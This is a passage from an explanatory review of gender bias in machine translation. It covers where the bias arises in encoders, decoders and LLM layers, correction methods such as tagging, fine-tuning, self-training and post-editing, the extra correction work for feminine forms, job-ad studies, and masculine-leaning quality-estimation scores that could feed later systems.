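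Picking the most likely next token, instead of using a beam of five, slightly narrowed the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases, from 28.0 to 25.8 points in German and from 36.7 to 34.6 in Spanish. This doesn't contradict Roberts and colleagues, who compared beam search with random sampling, because both methods here search for likely translations without random sampling.

### Between the source and the pronoun

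A system can also lose a person's gender between the encoder and the output. In *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022) traced gender information through a French–English system, using sentences like "La boulangère a terminé son travail" (the female baker has finished her work). French "son" can mean "his" or "her", so the system has to get the gender from "La boulangère". The system produced the right pronoun 76.5% of the time when both the article and the noun were masculine, but only 33.1% of the time when both were feminine.

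The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recover the subject's gender from the internal states of the other words. It was right about 88% of the time in the last layer of the encoder and 86% in that of the decoder. Information about the baker's gender had therefore reached the decoder, but the system often failed to use it.

To find out why, they trained a language model on the English side of the same text. Given "The baker has finished", it had to predict the next word from the English alone. The table compares its average probabilities with the translation system's for sentences in which both the French article and noun show gender.

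| | "His" | "Her" | Log-odds of "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.158 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| With a masculine French subject | 0.589 | 0.037 | 2.8 |
| With a feminine French subject | 0.278 | 0.216 | 0.3 |

The last column is an approximation calculated from the averages. If the language model is a fair guide to the translation system's starting point, the feminine subject shifted the log-odds toward "her" by about 1.7, about twice as far as the masculine subject shifted them toward "his". This was still not enough to offset the system's strong initial bias toward "his". In the training text as a whole, "his" was only twice as common as "her".

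Single-token feminine nouns were an exception, with an average probability of 0.315 for "her" and 0.232 for "his". With nouns of two or more tokens, "his" was more likely. Single-token nouns are also more common, and Wisniewski and colleagues, unlike Iluz and colleagues, didn't separate the effect of splitting from that of frequency, so the result isn't clear evidence that splitting words causes errors.

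They suggest that the way models learn contributes to the problem. Training adjusts a model more when it gives the correct word a low probability. If that probability is p, the adjustment to the word's score is proportional to 1 − p. The adjustment is therefore eight times as large when the correct word is "her" with a probability of 0.2 as when it is "his" with a probability of 0.9. Since "his" is usually a good guess, most sentences do little to teach the model the connection between the French subject and the English pronoun.

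As a test, they trained the system with an extra penalty for confusing "his", "her" and "its". Accuracy for feminine subjects rose by only two to three points, so the lack of such a penalty explains at most a small part of the errors. They conclude that the bias has several causes.

### Large language models

The best evidence that embeddings cause gender bias in language models comes from Vig and colleagues (2020), who found, according to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, that the embedding layer had a stronger effect on the bias than any other layer when a model wrote freely. But translation is different because the source sentence limits what the model can say.

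*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares four ways of changing h, the final internal state in Llama 2, without changing the output embeddings. Depending on the method, words of the other gender became more likely than words of the original gender in 81% to 99% of cases. The model can therefore favor either gender with the same output embeddings.

The result again shows that a model's internal numbers are a poor guide to its behaviour. With one method, the output favoured the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a classifier could still recover the original gender from h 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change.

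Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) ran the experiment closest to translation, in *Dual Debiasing*. They used ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. Their prompts asked for a German translation of sentences like "The doctor is there", where the next word would be "Der" or "Die". They then edited 11 layers in the upper part of the model, but not the embeddings, to weaken the connection between the occupation and the article.

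One version of the method reduced the stereotype gap on WinoMT (ΔS) from 30.5 to 20.5 in German, but increased the gap between men and women (ΔG) from 3.7 to 10.0. A second version, meant to preserve real gender information such as the difference between "king" and "queen", reduced ΔS to 22.6 and left ΔG almost unchanged at 3.3. In Czech, the second version reduced ΔS from 26.3 to 18.0 but increased ΔG from 2.1 to 14.6.

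So the later layers carry a substantial part of the stereotype in this model, and researchers can reduce it without changing the embeddings. The association may still have first entered through the input embeddings, since the later layers build on them.

Edits based only on German prompts also reduced ΔS in other languages, from 26.3 to 15.1 in Czech and from 10.2 to 4.0 in Russian. This would be hard to explain if the stereotype were stored only in the output embeddings of "Der" and "Die", words that Czech and Russian don't use. The size of the effect in German is less certain, because the paper gives ΔS as both 22.6 and 14.4 for what appears to be the same edit.

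The researchers also examined how the edited layers represent gender in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Factual gender was concentrated in relatively few directions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over many more. The method removed between 304 and 782 directions from each layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that one direction captured most of the difference between words like "she" and "he", but removing a single direction from this model would leave most of the stereotypical association in place.

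## What correction achieves

Developers can correct a system's gender choices without knowing which part of the system causes them. They can add information to the input, train the system further on different sentences, or edit the finished translation. Most of these methods help the system follow a gender cue, and researchers can score the results because the cue makes only one gender right. "The doctor finished early" has no such cue, so "El doctor" and "La doctora" are equally good translations, and it is harder to define a correction.

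### Marking the speaker's gender

In French, "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" if a man is speaking and "je suis heureuse" if a woman is. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) tagged each English sentence with the speaker's gender, as in "FEMALE Madam President". They trained two systems on Europarl sentences for each of ten target languages, one with tags and one without.

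With gender tags, BLEU scores rose significantly in French (from 37.8 to 39.3), Italian and Danish (0.3 points each), and fell by 0.5 points in Finnish. The other six languages showed no significant change. BLEU is a crude measure here, because usually only a word or two in a sentence shows the speaker's gender. In French, sentences spoken by men gained almost as much as those spoken by women (1.1 and 1.2 points). The gap was wider in sentences containing "I", where those spoken by women gained 1.25 points and those spoken by men 0.66. The tagged system wrote "heureuse" for a woman where the untagged one had written "heureux", but both systems used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

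Danish doesn't mark the speaker's gender, so the gain in Danish can't come from better agreement. Vanmassenhove and colleagues think the tags also affected word choice. In their French data, men used "crois" (believe) more than women, while both used the less confident "pense" (think) about equally often. A tag meant to correct an adjective's ending could also make a woman sound less certain than she did in English.

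*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) measured how accurately speech translation systems translate gendered words. Giving the systems the speaker's gender raised this accuracy by up to 30 points in Italian and French without reducing overall quality.

A correct tag adds a cue to a sentence that lacks one. In the earlier calculation, a system that falls back on the majority form amplifies the skew only in sentences without a cue. If every sentence had a correct tag and the system always followed it, that amplification would disappear, whatever associations the embeddings contained. But a tag for the speaker's gender doesn't help with "The doctor finished early" unless the doctor is speaking.

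### Further training on 388 sentences

A single tag also can't handle "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", because the sentence mentions two people. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) instead took systems that were already trained and trained them further on a tiny balanced set of 388 sentences like "The engineer finished her work". The set has one sentence with "his" and one with "her" for each of 194 occupations. The extra training took minutes on one graphics processor.

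For comparison, they also took the sentences with gendered words from the original training text, swapped words like "he" and "she" in the English, and had the system translate the swapped sentences. They then trained on both the swapped and unswapped sentences. The table gives WinoMT accuracy and, in brackets, BLEU on ordinary text.

| Version | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% (42.7) | 49.6% (27.8) | 51.3% (23.8) |
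| Swapped and unswapped training text | 64.0% (42.5) | 52.8% (27.7) | 48.3% (23.8) |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% (40.8) | 68.6% (26.7) | 65.7% (22.9) |
| 388 sentences, full training | 85.3% (36.5) | 72.4% (25.3) | 72.6% (22.5) |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty for forgetting | 74.2% (42.2) | 67.8% (27.2) | 65.2% (23.3) |

The 388 sentences did far more than the millions of sentences in the German comparison set, probably because the system had translated the swapped sentences itself and repeated its own errors. But full training on such monotonous text cost 6.2 BLEU points in German, since the system partly forgot how to translate anything else. To limit this, Saunders and Byrne added a penalty to the training loss:

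L = L_new + λ × Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_j,old)²

Here θ_j is one of the model's numbers, θ_j,old is its value before the extra training, and F_j estimates how much the original system depends on it. With λ = 1, changing a number by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the loss if F_j is 10, but only 0.004 if F_j is 0.1. The system therefore learns from the new sentences mainly by changing numbers that matter little for the old ones. With this penalty, the BLEU score fell by about half a point in each language. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a simpler remedy by Costa-jussà and de Jorge, who mixed general text into the balanced sentences.

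Part of the improvement came from learning the feminine forms of particular jobs. When Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation that appears in WinoMT and replaced them with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work", accuracy rose by 11 points in German, 14.5 in Spanish and 5 in Hebrew. With the full set and the same early stopping, it rose by 18, 19 and 14 points.

The extra training corrected the masculine default more thoroughly than the stereotypes. With the early stop, the gap between men and women (ΔG) fell from 15.1 to −3.3 in Hebrew, while the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases (ΔS) fell only from 26.4 to 20.2. In German, ΔG fell from 18.6 to −0.7 and ΔS from 13.4 to 6.5. Iluz and colleagues trained only the embeddings, on very similar sentences, and their ΔS widened in German. This suggests that stereotypes weaken only if the layers above the embeddings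 change too, although the two studies used different systems and calculated ΔS slightly differently.

### Training on the system's own best translations

Invented sentences like "The engineer finished her work" don't much resemble ordinary text. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, by Choubey, Currey and colleagues at Amazon, instead uses real English sentences that mention only women or only men. The researchers' system translated these sentences, and a program discarded every translation that contained a masculine word when the sentence was about women, or a feminine word when it was about men. The researchers then added equal numbers of the remaining translations about women and about men to the training text and trained a new system.

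The filter is strict because it can't distinguish people from things. It rejected a correct German translation of "She had her share of sorrows" because "Anteil" (share) is a masculine noun. The researchers checked a random sample of the German translations. Among translations of sentences about women, 86% were good but discarded by the filter, and only 6% were good and kept. However, the filter let through no errors in the sample.

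| Target language | WinoMT before | WinoMT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 85.4% | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| French | 66.2% | 71.0% | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 48.6% | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Italian | 38.8% | 50.0% | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Russian | 34.1% | 39.0% | 25.7 | 26.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.8% with no loss of quality. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen text raised it only to 52.7%. Adding just the sentences about women raised it to 57.3%, while adding just those about men barely raised it. In all five original training texts, sentences about men outnumbered sentences about women by at least 2.6 to 1, and in German by nearly 7 to 1, so the system had mainly lacked examples of women.

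Choubey and colleagues also applied Hard-Debiasing to the encoder's embeddings, which raised the original system's average by 0.1 points. Changing the text therefore helped far more than changing the embeddings. However, Hard-Debiasing leaves a lot of gender information in the embeddings, so a more thorough method might have done better.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement in German (from 79% to 93%) and Italian (from 50% to 65%), but not in Russian, where they judged 80% of the translations correct before and 79% after. The automatic score for the original Russian system was 34%, far below the annotators' 80%, which casts doubt on the automatic scores for Russian, including the apparent five-point gain.

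The gains were also smaller on sentences from real talks. For women, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 41.9% in Italian and from 57.5% to 60.9% in French. For men, it rose by about three points in Italian and fell by about one in French.

### Instructions and context for language models

A user can state a person's gender in a prompt to a large language model or include the surrounding text. Savoldi and colleagues note in their 2025 review that a typical dedicated translation system can process about 512 tokens at once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle up to two million. The input to a large language model can therefore include a gender cue from ten pages earlier.

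Language models may also use the cues within a sentence better than dedicated translation systems do. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues entered an Italian sentence in which someone recalls wanting to be "un ballerino sexy" (a sexy male dancer) since he was a boy. DeepL and Google Translate rendered this in German as "eine sexy Tänzerin" (a sexy female dancer). GPT-4 and Gemini kept the dancer male without any instruction about gender, but this is only one sentence.

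*The power of Prompts* (2024) tested instructions more systematically and, after much trial and error, found one that raised an instruction-tuned model's WinoMT score by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish. A prompt found this way may work better on the test than on other text. But *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* found that GPT-3.5 did not handle gender systematically in Italian even when prompted to.

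*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) used a Llama model to produce a masculine and a feminine version of each translation. The model's translations were more accurate than those of NLLB, a dedicated translation system, and about as biased. The two versions differed, as intended, when the source left the gender open, but mostly agreed when the source made it clearer, so the model was not simply applying the requested gender regardless of the source.

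Instructions to avoid gender altogether often failed in the 2025 tests on mGeNTE. The models tested are all several generations old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

### Correcting the finished translation

Correction can also happen after the original system has produced a translation. Saunders and Byrne took a finished translation, listed the other gender forms of each word, and had a second model choose the most probable combination. The method could change "der Arzt" (the male doctor) to "die Ärztin" (the female doctor), but it could not replace the doctor with a nurse or reorder the sentence. The second model was the one fully trained on the 388 sentences. It translated ordinary text badly on its own, but here it chose only the genders. On their own systems, the method reached 81.7% in German, 68.4% in Spanish and 63.8% in Hebrew, and lowered BLEU by at most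 0.2 points.

Because the method needs only the output, it could also be applied to the translations that Stanovsky and colleagues collected from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SYSTRAN.

| Target language | Accuracy of the four systems before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 48.6% to 74.1% | 78.4% to 82.0% |
| Spanish | 45.6% to 59.4% | 65.8% to 71.1% |
| Hebrew | 46.6% to 53.7% | 62.5% to 64.6% |

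The four systems started far apart but were nearly equal after correction. The result depended mainly on the second model and hardly at all on how biased the first one was. A successful correction is also no evidence about what caused the original errors, since nobody had examined the internal workings of these systems.

In September 2026, a team at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced HGAST, a correction tool for English speech translated into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, "I went" ends in "gaya" if a man is speaking and "gayi" if a woman is, and translation systems often use the masculine form for women. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool first estimates the speaker's gender from the voice. It then works out which verb form the sentence needs, uses a language model to substitute approved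 words, and checks that the meaning, grammar and structure have not changed. The translation system does not need retraining.

Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) puts the tool's accuracy for female speakers at up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. The benefit depends on how often the uncorrected systems were already right and whether the tool introduces errors for male speakers.

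In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to the training data. They used a language model to rewrite translations to match each speaker's gender, then trained a speech system on the corrected text. Translations for female speakers improved by 70 percentage points, so the original system was right for at most 30% of them.

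Both projects use the speaker's voice as a gender cue, which can be misleading. Conti and colleagues warn that a system can misgender people by making assumptions about their voices as well as by defaulting to the masculine. *Different Speech Translation Models* (2025) argues that inferring gender from sound should not be the default. Bansal and colleagues also offer a version for when the speaker's gender is known or the system should not guess it.

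Translation into Hindi can also lose a gender that is explicit in the English. "Usne roti khayi" can mean "he ate bread" or "she ate bread", because the verb agrees with "roti" (bread). *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) counts it as a failure when a reader can't recover the gender, and selects among candidate translations to avoid this. A neutral translation is sometimes the goal, but it can be an error when the English specifies a gender.

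### When there is no cue

The training methods described here all use sentences in which a word such as "her" settles the gender, so they may not change how a system translates sentences without such a word. After self-training, Choubey and colleagues' German system was right about as often for women as for men, but its F1 score was 4.4 points lower for men, so its masculine forms must have been wrong more often than its feminine ones. A likely reason is that it still used the masculine in most of WinoMT's 240 sentences without a gender cue, where using either gender lowers that gender's precision.

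Reducing the skew in a model's probabilities may not change its translations either. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of "El doctor" from 86% to 51%. A system that always outputs the more likely form still writes "El doctor" every time. If the probability drops to 49%, it writes "La doctora" every time. To get a mix of both forms, developers would also have to change the decoding, which is how the system chooses words based on their probabilities.

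Developers could have the system choose at random, but the same doctor might be a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. They would also have to choose the proportions. Matching the training text would end the amplification relative to that text but keep most doctors masculine, while an even split would match neither the text nor the workforce. Using neutral wording or showing both forms avoids the choice but has the drawbacks already described. Developers can't use accuracy scores to decide between these policies.

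### Is there a simple fix?

The experts at Schiebinger's workshop in 2012 thought they could fix the problem. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers, 51 of which propose a way to reduce gender bias, and found "no clear winner" among them. Some retrain the system, some adjust embeddings, and ten rewrite the finished text, for example from masculine to feminine or from gendered to neutral. They are hard to compare because each addresses its own version of the problem, usually on its own test and in a few languages. Of the 133 papers, 58 cover English–German, 118 work on single sentences, and 105 treat gender as binary.

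A fix for one kind of sentence may also miss a related one. A balanced list of occupations, for example, doesn't cover sentences about couples. Savoldi and colleagues had four systems, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into German, French and Italian. The systems always made the girl's partner a man and usually made the boy's partner a man too, which the researchers attributed to a masculine default stronger than the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman.

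Their main objection is that nobody agrees on what an unbiased system would do. Language norms change, and people who agree on what is harmful can still want different translations. They conclude that no single technical fix is likely to solve the problem.

The largest gains are consistent with this but limit how far it applies. Bansal and colleagues' 70-point gain, the 30-point gain from giving speech systems the speaker's gender, and SYSTRAN's rise from 48.6% to 78.4% in German all concern cases where the right gender is available. Technical fixes work well in those cases and can do so with little or no loss of quality, although the self-training results suggest smaller gains on natural text than on WinoMT. The review's argument is strongest for sentences without a gender cue, which were far more common than gender errors in the ordinary text Rescigno and colleagues studied.

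Savoldi and colleagues see some promise in personalisation, in which a system learns or asks how a user wants to handle gender. This would suit people who disagree about neutral forms, and the system would not have to guess a speaker's gender from their voice. But users would have to disclose their gender to a translation service, which would then have to protect that information.

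## Whether the skew harms users and returns to later systems

Until systems learn how each user wants to handle gender, people who get the wrong form have to correct it themselves. If translations about women need more corrections than translations about men, the skew makes more work for some users than for others. Uncorrected translations can also end up in the training text of later systems, which might then be more skewed than the first. Comparing one system's output with its own training text measures neither effect.

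### The cost of correcting a translation

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work the corrections take. They recruited 88 people to correct Google Translate's output from English. Of these, 74 were professional translators working into Italian, Spanish or German, and 14 were Italian high-school students. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, and all required gendered words in translation.

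Each set had 250 sentences. For every sentence, one participant corrected the translation so that the people in it were women, and another so that they were men. Each participant worked on about 15 sentences of each kind and never saw the same translation twice. Participants were told to make only essential corrections. The first figure in each cell below is for the feminine versions and the second is for the masculine.

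| Text and participants | Hours and minutes | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies with a gender cue, professionals | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, talks without a cue, professionals | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue, professionals | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, biographies without a cue, professionals | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
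| German, biographies without a cue, professionals | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long to correct as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. (The paper's introduction gives the figure for edits as four times, which doesn't match its averages.) The gap was smallest when the English contained a cue such as "she", but even then the feminine versions took 36% longer. The gap was wider for the students than for professionals working on the same kind of text, because the students corrected little besides gender, while the professionals also improved other wording in both versions.

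The ratio is probably too high, because Savoldi and colleagues counted zero seconds for any sentence that needed no correction, even though someone had to read it. In German, 210 of the 250 masculine versions needed no correction. If reading each unchanged sentence took five seconds, the German ratio would fall from about 4.3 to about 2.8.

The researchers also estimated what a customer would pay a professional for these corrections in Italian. They used a published price scheme that charges 35% of the full rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for 10 to 20. At a full rate of €0.09 per word, correcting 5,629 words would cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones, a difference of 14%.

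That difference depends on the threshold at which the price rises. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words, just above it. Two of the three Italian sets were below it, so if the customer had ordered the sets separately, only the biographies without a cue would have cost more. Many translators instead charge a fixed price per word, so the customer pays the same for both versions and the translator isn't paid for the extra work.

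Automatic scores predicted this effort poorly. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gap in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the gaps in edits and time. The correlations were only −0.19 and −0.18. A system that narrows its gender gap in BLEU may therefore save its users little work.

### What the experiment leaves out

Biographies and CVs often mention people's gender, but recipes and product manuals rarely do, so correcting a page would usually cost less than in this experiment. The experiment also covers only Google Translate, and users of a large language model could avoid some corrections by stating the gender in the prompt.

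The participants also knew which gender they needed and could read the translation, which many users of machine translation can't. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reviews evidence that users lose more trust when a translation reads badly than when it gets the meaning wrong. "El doctor" reads well even when the doctor is a woman, so someone who doesn't know Spanish would send it uncorrected. The experiment measures the effort of fixing wrong genders, so it doesn't capture the harm from those that users miss.

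### From translations to jobs

There appears to be no direct evidence that translated text affects hiring or career choice. Skewed translations could plausibly affect who applies for a job or who gets it, because a masculine noun makes readers somewhat more likely to picture a man. Researchers could test this by showing some people a machine-translated advertisement for an "ingeniero" (male engineer) and others a neutral version, then counting the applications, but no such study appears to exist.

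The closest experiments used advertisements written by people. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) randomly varied the titles of 1,898 advertisements from a German job platform. Half kept a generic masculine such as "Entwickler" (developer), and the rest used a form like "Entwickler:in", which includes women. In business and management, the inclusive form raised applications from women by about 50% without reducing those from men. It had no clear effect in marketing and sales or in IT as a whole, and the average effect across all three fields was indistinguishable from zero.

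In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) ran a similar experiment with 2,535 advertisements on a Spanish-language platform for technology jobs. Staff rewrote a random half of them, changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o", for instance. The average effect on women's share of applicants was zero. But among the rewritten advertisements with the fewest other rewritten ones listed nearby, the share was 3.7 percentage points higher than the 14.6% for advertisements left unchanged. Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that applicants treat neutral wording as a sign of what the employer is like, and that the sign loses its value once it is common.

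If they are right, a masculine job title in an obviously machine-translated advertisement should matter less than one the employer chose, because it reveals little about the employer. A translation system could still do some harm by turning "ingeniera/o" into a plain masculine in another language, since that removes a signal the employer meant to send.

Other studies of job advertisements are less conclusive. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, found that the share of women among people viewing advertisements on the platform StepStone varied with the type of gender-sensitive title. Employers who choose such titles may also differ in other ways, so the titles may not be the cause. *What Job Would You Apply To?* reports that inclusive language raised women's stated interest in jobs among 5,679 participants in five Latin American countries,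 but people who say a job interests them may not apply for it.

In an experiment by Formanowicz and colleagues, 331 participants judged female applicants as more competent, and made more favourable hiring decisions about them, when they used a feminine job title instead of a masculine one. A system that gives a woman a masculine title when translating her CV into German could therefore put her at a disadvantage, unless the employer attributes the title to the software.

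Programs may also read translations. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested several multilingual models that rank job titles by how well they match a given title. It compared the rankings for masculine and feminine forms in four languages, and every model showed some gender bias. So a wrong gender in a translated CV could change which vacancies a program suggests, but the paper didn't test translated titles.

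### Quality scores that favour the masculine

A skew could also grow from one system to the next. For that to happen, a system's output would have to be more skewed than its training text, as OPUS-MT's was. Developers would then have to train a new system partly on such output, without removing the skew when they select the text. The new system's translations would also have to be more skewed than the old one's.

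Developers often select text with quality estimation programs, which score a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and need no human translation as a model. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 of them on translations from English into up to eight languages. For each sentence without a gender cue, professional translators had written a masculine and a feminine version that were otherwise identical. The researchers calculated

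ratio = score of the feminine version / score of the masculine version

A fair program should score the masculine and feminine versions of a translation equally, giving a ratio of 1. Most of the programs scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. In a separate test in Italian, Spanish and German, most of them also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, even though the English didn't specify gender.

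A model can have a ratio close to 1 and still make many errors. The language model Mistral 7B averaged 0.9961, but it often gave both versions the same score because it didn't detect the difference. When the sentence contained a clear cue, it failed to score the correct version higher in 74% of cases. CometKiwi 22, a dedicated program, failed in only 11%, but 1.7 times as often for women as for men. When the cue was in the previous sentence and the researchers also supplied that sentence's translation, CometKiwi 22 failed 6.7 times as often for women as for men.

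Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, ran a larger test for the 2025 WMT competition. They started from the 9,805 texts about occupations that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had used to test translation systems. They added Turkish and Finnish versions of the English texts and paired each text with masculine and feminine translations into 11 languages. Filtering left 289,443 pairs of translations. All ten scoring programs gave significantly different scores to the masculine and feminine translations.

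To compare programs with different scales, the researchers divided the average difference by the range of the scores:

difference in % = 100 × |masculine score − feminine score| / (highest score − lowest score)

The results ran from 3% to 104%. The 104% figure is impossible if the range covers all the individual scores, because no difference can exceed that range. The researchers may have calculated the range from averages, so the percentages are best read as a rough ranking.

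The programs scored the masculine version higher on average for ships' engineers and plumbers, and the feminine version higher for models, childcare workers and midwives. The average differences were 15% to 18% for the ten occupations with the strongest masculine lean, but only 1% to 7% for the ten with the strongest feminine lean. Since the tenth of these was already close to zero, nearly all other occupations must lean masculine or hardly at all. Translation systems similarly default to the masculine, with a few stereotyped exceptions.

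A language model wrote the translations in *GAMBIT+*, producing one version and then changing the gender to get the other. If it usually started with the masculine, some feminine versions may read less naturally. That concern doesn't apply to the translations Zaranis and colleagues used, because professionals wrote both versions.

### What happens when developers use the scores

Even a small difference in scores can matter when developers discard translations that score below a threshold. Zaranis and colleagues used the program CometKiwi 23 XXL to score Italian translations of sentences without a gender cue. A typical threshold of 0.8 kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones.

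If the text starts with equal numbers of feminine and masculine forms, the feminine share after filtering is 63 / (63 + 75), or 46%. Whatever the starting point, filtering at these rates multiplies the odds of a feminine form by 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84. This changes little for a noun that is nearly always masculine. But if 52% of a noun's translations are feminine, filtering lowers the share to 48%, and a system that always defaults to the more common form then switches from the feminine to the masculine in every sentence without a gender cue.

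Developers also use such programs to choose among several translations of a sentence. Zaranis and colleagues used TowerInstruct to generate 50 candidate translations for each sentence without a cue, in six languages, and kept the one with the highest score. They measured the skew by subtracting matches with the masculine human translation from matches with the feminine one. TowerInstruct's ordinary output scored −45.7. Selection with CometKiwi 22 slightly increased the skew (−46.8), while selection with CometKiwi 23 XXL slightly reduced it (−43.5).

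This is surprising, because CometKiwi 23 XXL preferred the masculine more strongly when two translations differed only in gender. Real candidate translations also differ in other ways, and those differences apparently mattered more. In any case, most of the skew was there before the selection.

### Machine-translated pages

A system's output can reach later systems even if developers don't reuse it on purpose, because web pages already contain a lot of it. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of each other and found that 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages.

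That figure is a share of the sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. In the underlying collection, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a counterpart in another language, counting originals as well as translations. The evidence that machines produced many of the translations is indirect. Average quality scores fell from 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more, and few people would pay translators to put low-quality advice articles into eight languages. The share of such text was highest in languages with little other text online.

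Thompson and colleagues found that English sentences with versions in eight or more languages averaged 60 characters, compared with 104 for those in only two. Short sentences have less room for a gender cue, so gender errors could be common in this text, though the study didn't look at gender.

Some arithmetic suggests that a later system trained on these pages need not be more skewed. Take the earlier example of a system that uses the majority form when a sentence has no cue, and so turns a masculine share of 70% into 88%. If that output makes up a fifth of the next system's training text, the masculine share of the text rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 88% = 73.6%. But the masculine was already the majority form, so the next system would use it in every sentence without a cue either way. If it follows the same cues as the first, its output is still 88% masculine.

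The output would become more skewed if the new system followed cues less well. This could happen, since Iluz and colleagues found that OPUS-MT used gendered forms less accurately when they were rarer in the training text. Each round of reuse could make feminine forms a little rarer and harder to learn.

### Has anyone measured the whole loop?

No published study appears to follow gender in translation through the whole loop, from one system's output to the training text and output of the next. Researchers have measured several steps separately, on different systems. They have compared one system's output with its training text, shown that quality scores favour masculine forms, and tested how using those scores affects filtered text and the choice among candidate translations. They have also estimated how common translated sentences are on the web, but not the gender choices in them.

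The nearest example comes from image labelling. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a program that labelled activities in photographs and whose labels became part of the training data for the next round. In activities where women were originally 20% to 40% of the people, the program labelled fewer than 10% as women after 16 rounds. Such a loop can amplify a skew substantially in image labelling, though the speed depends on how much new human-labelled data each round includes.

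Training a translation system on its own output doesn't have to make a gender skew worse. In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, it improved gender accuracy when the researchers filtered and balanced the translations by gender.
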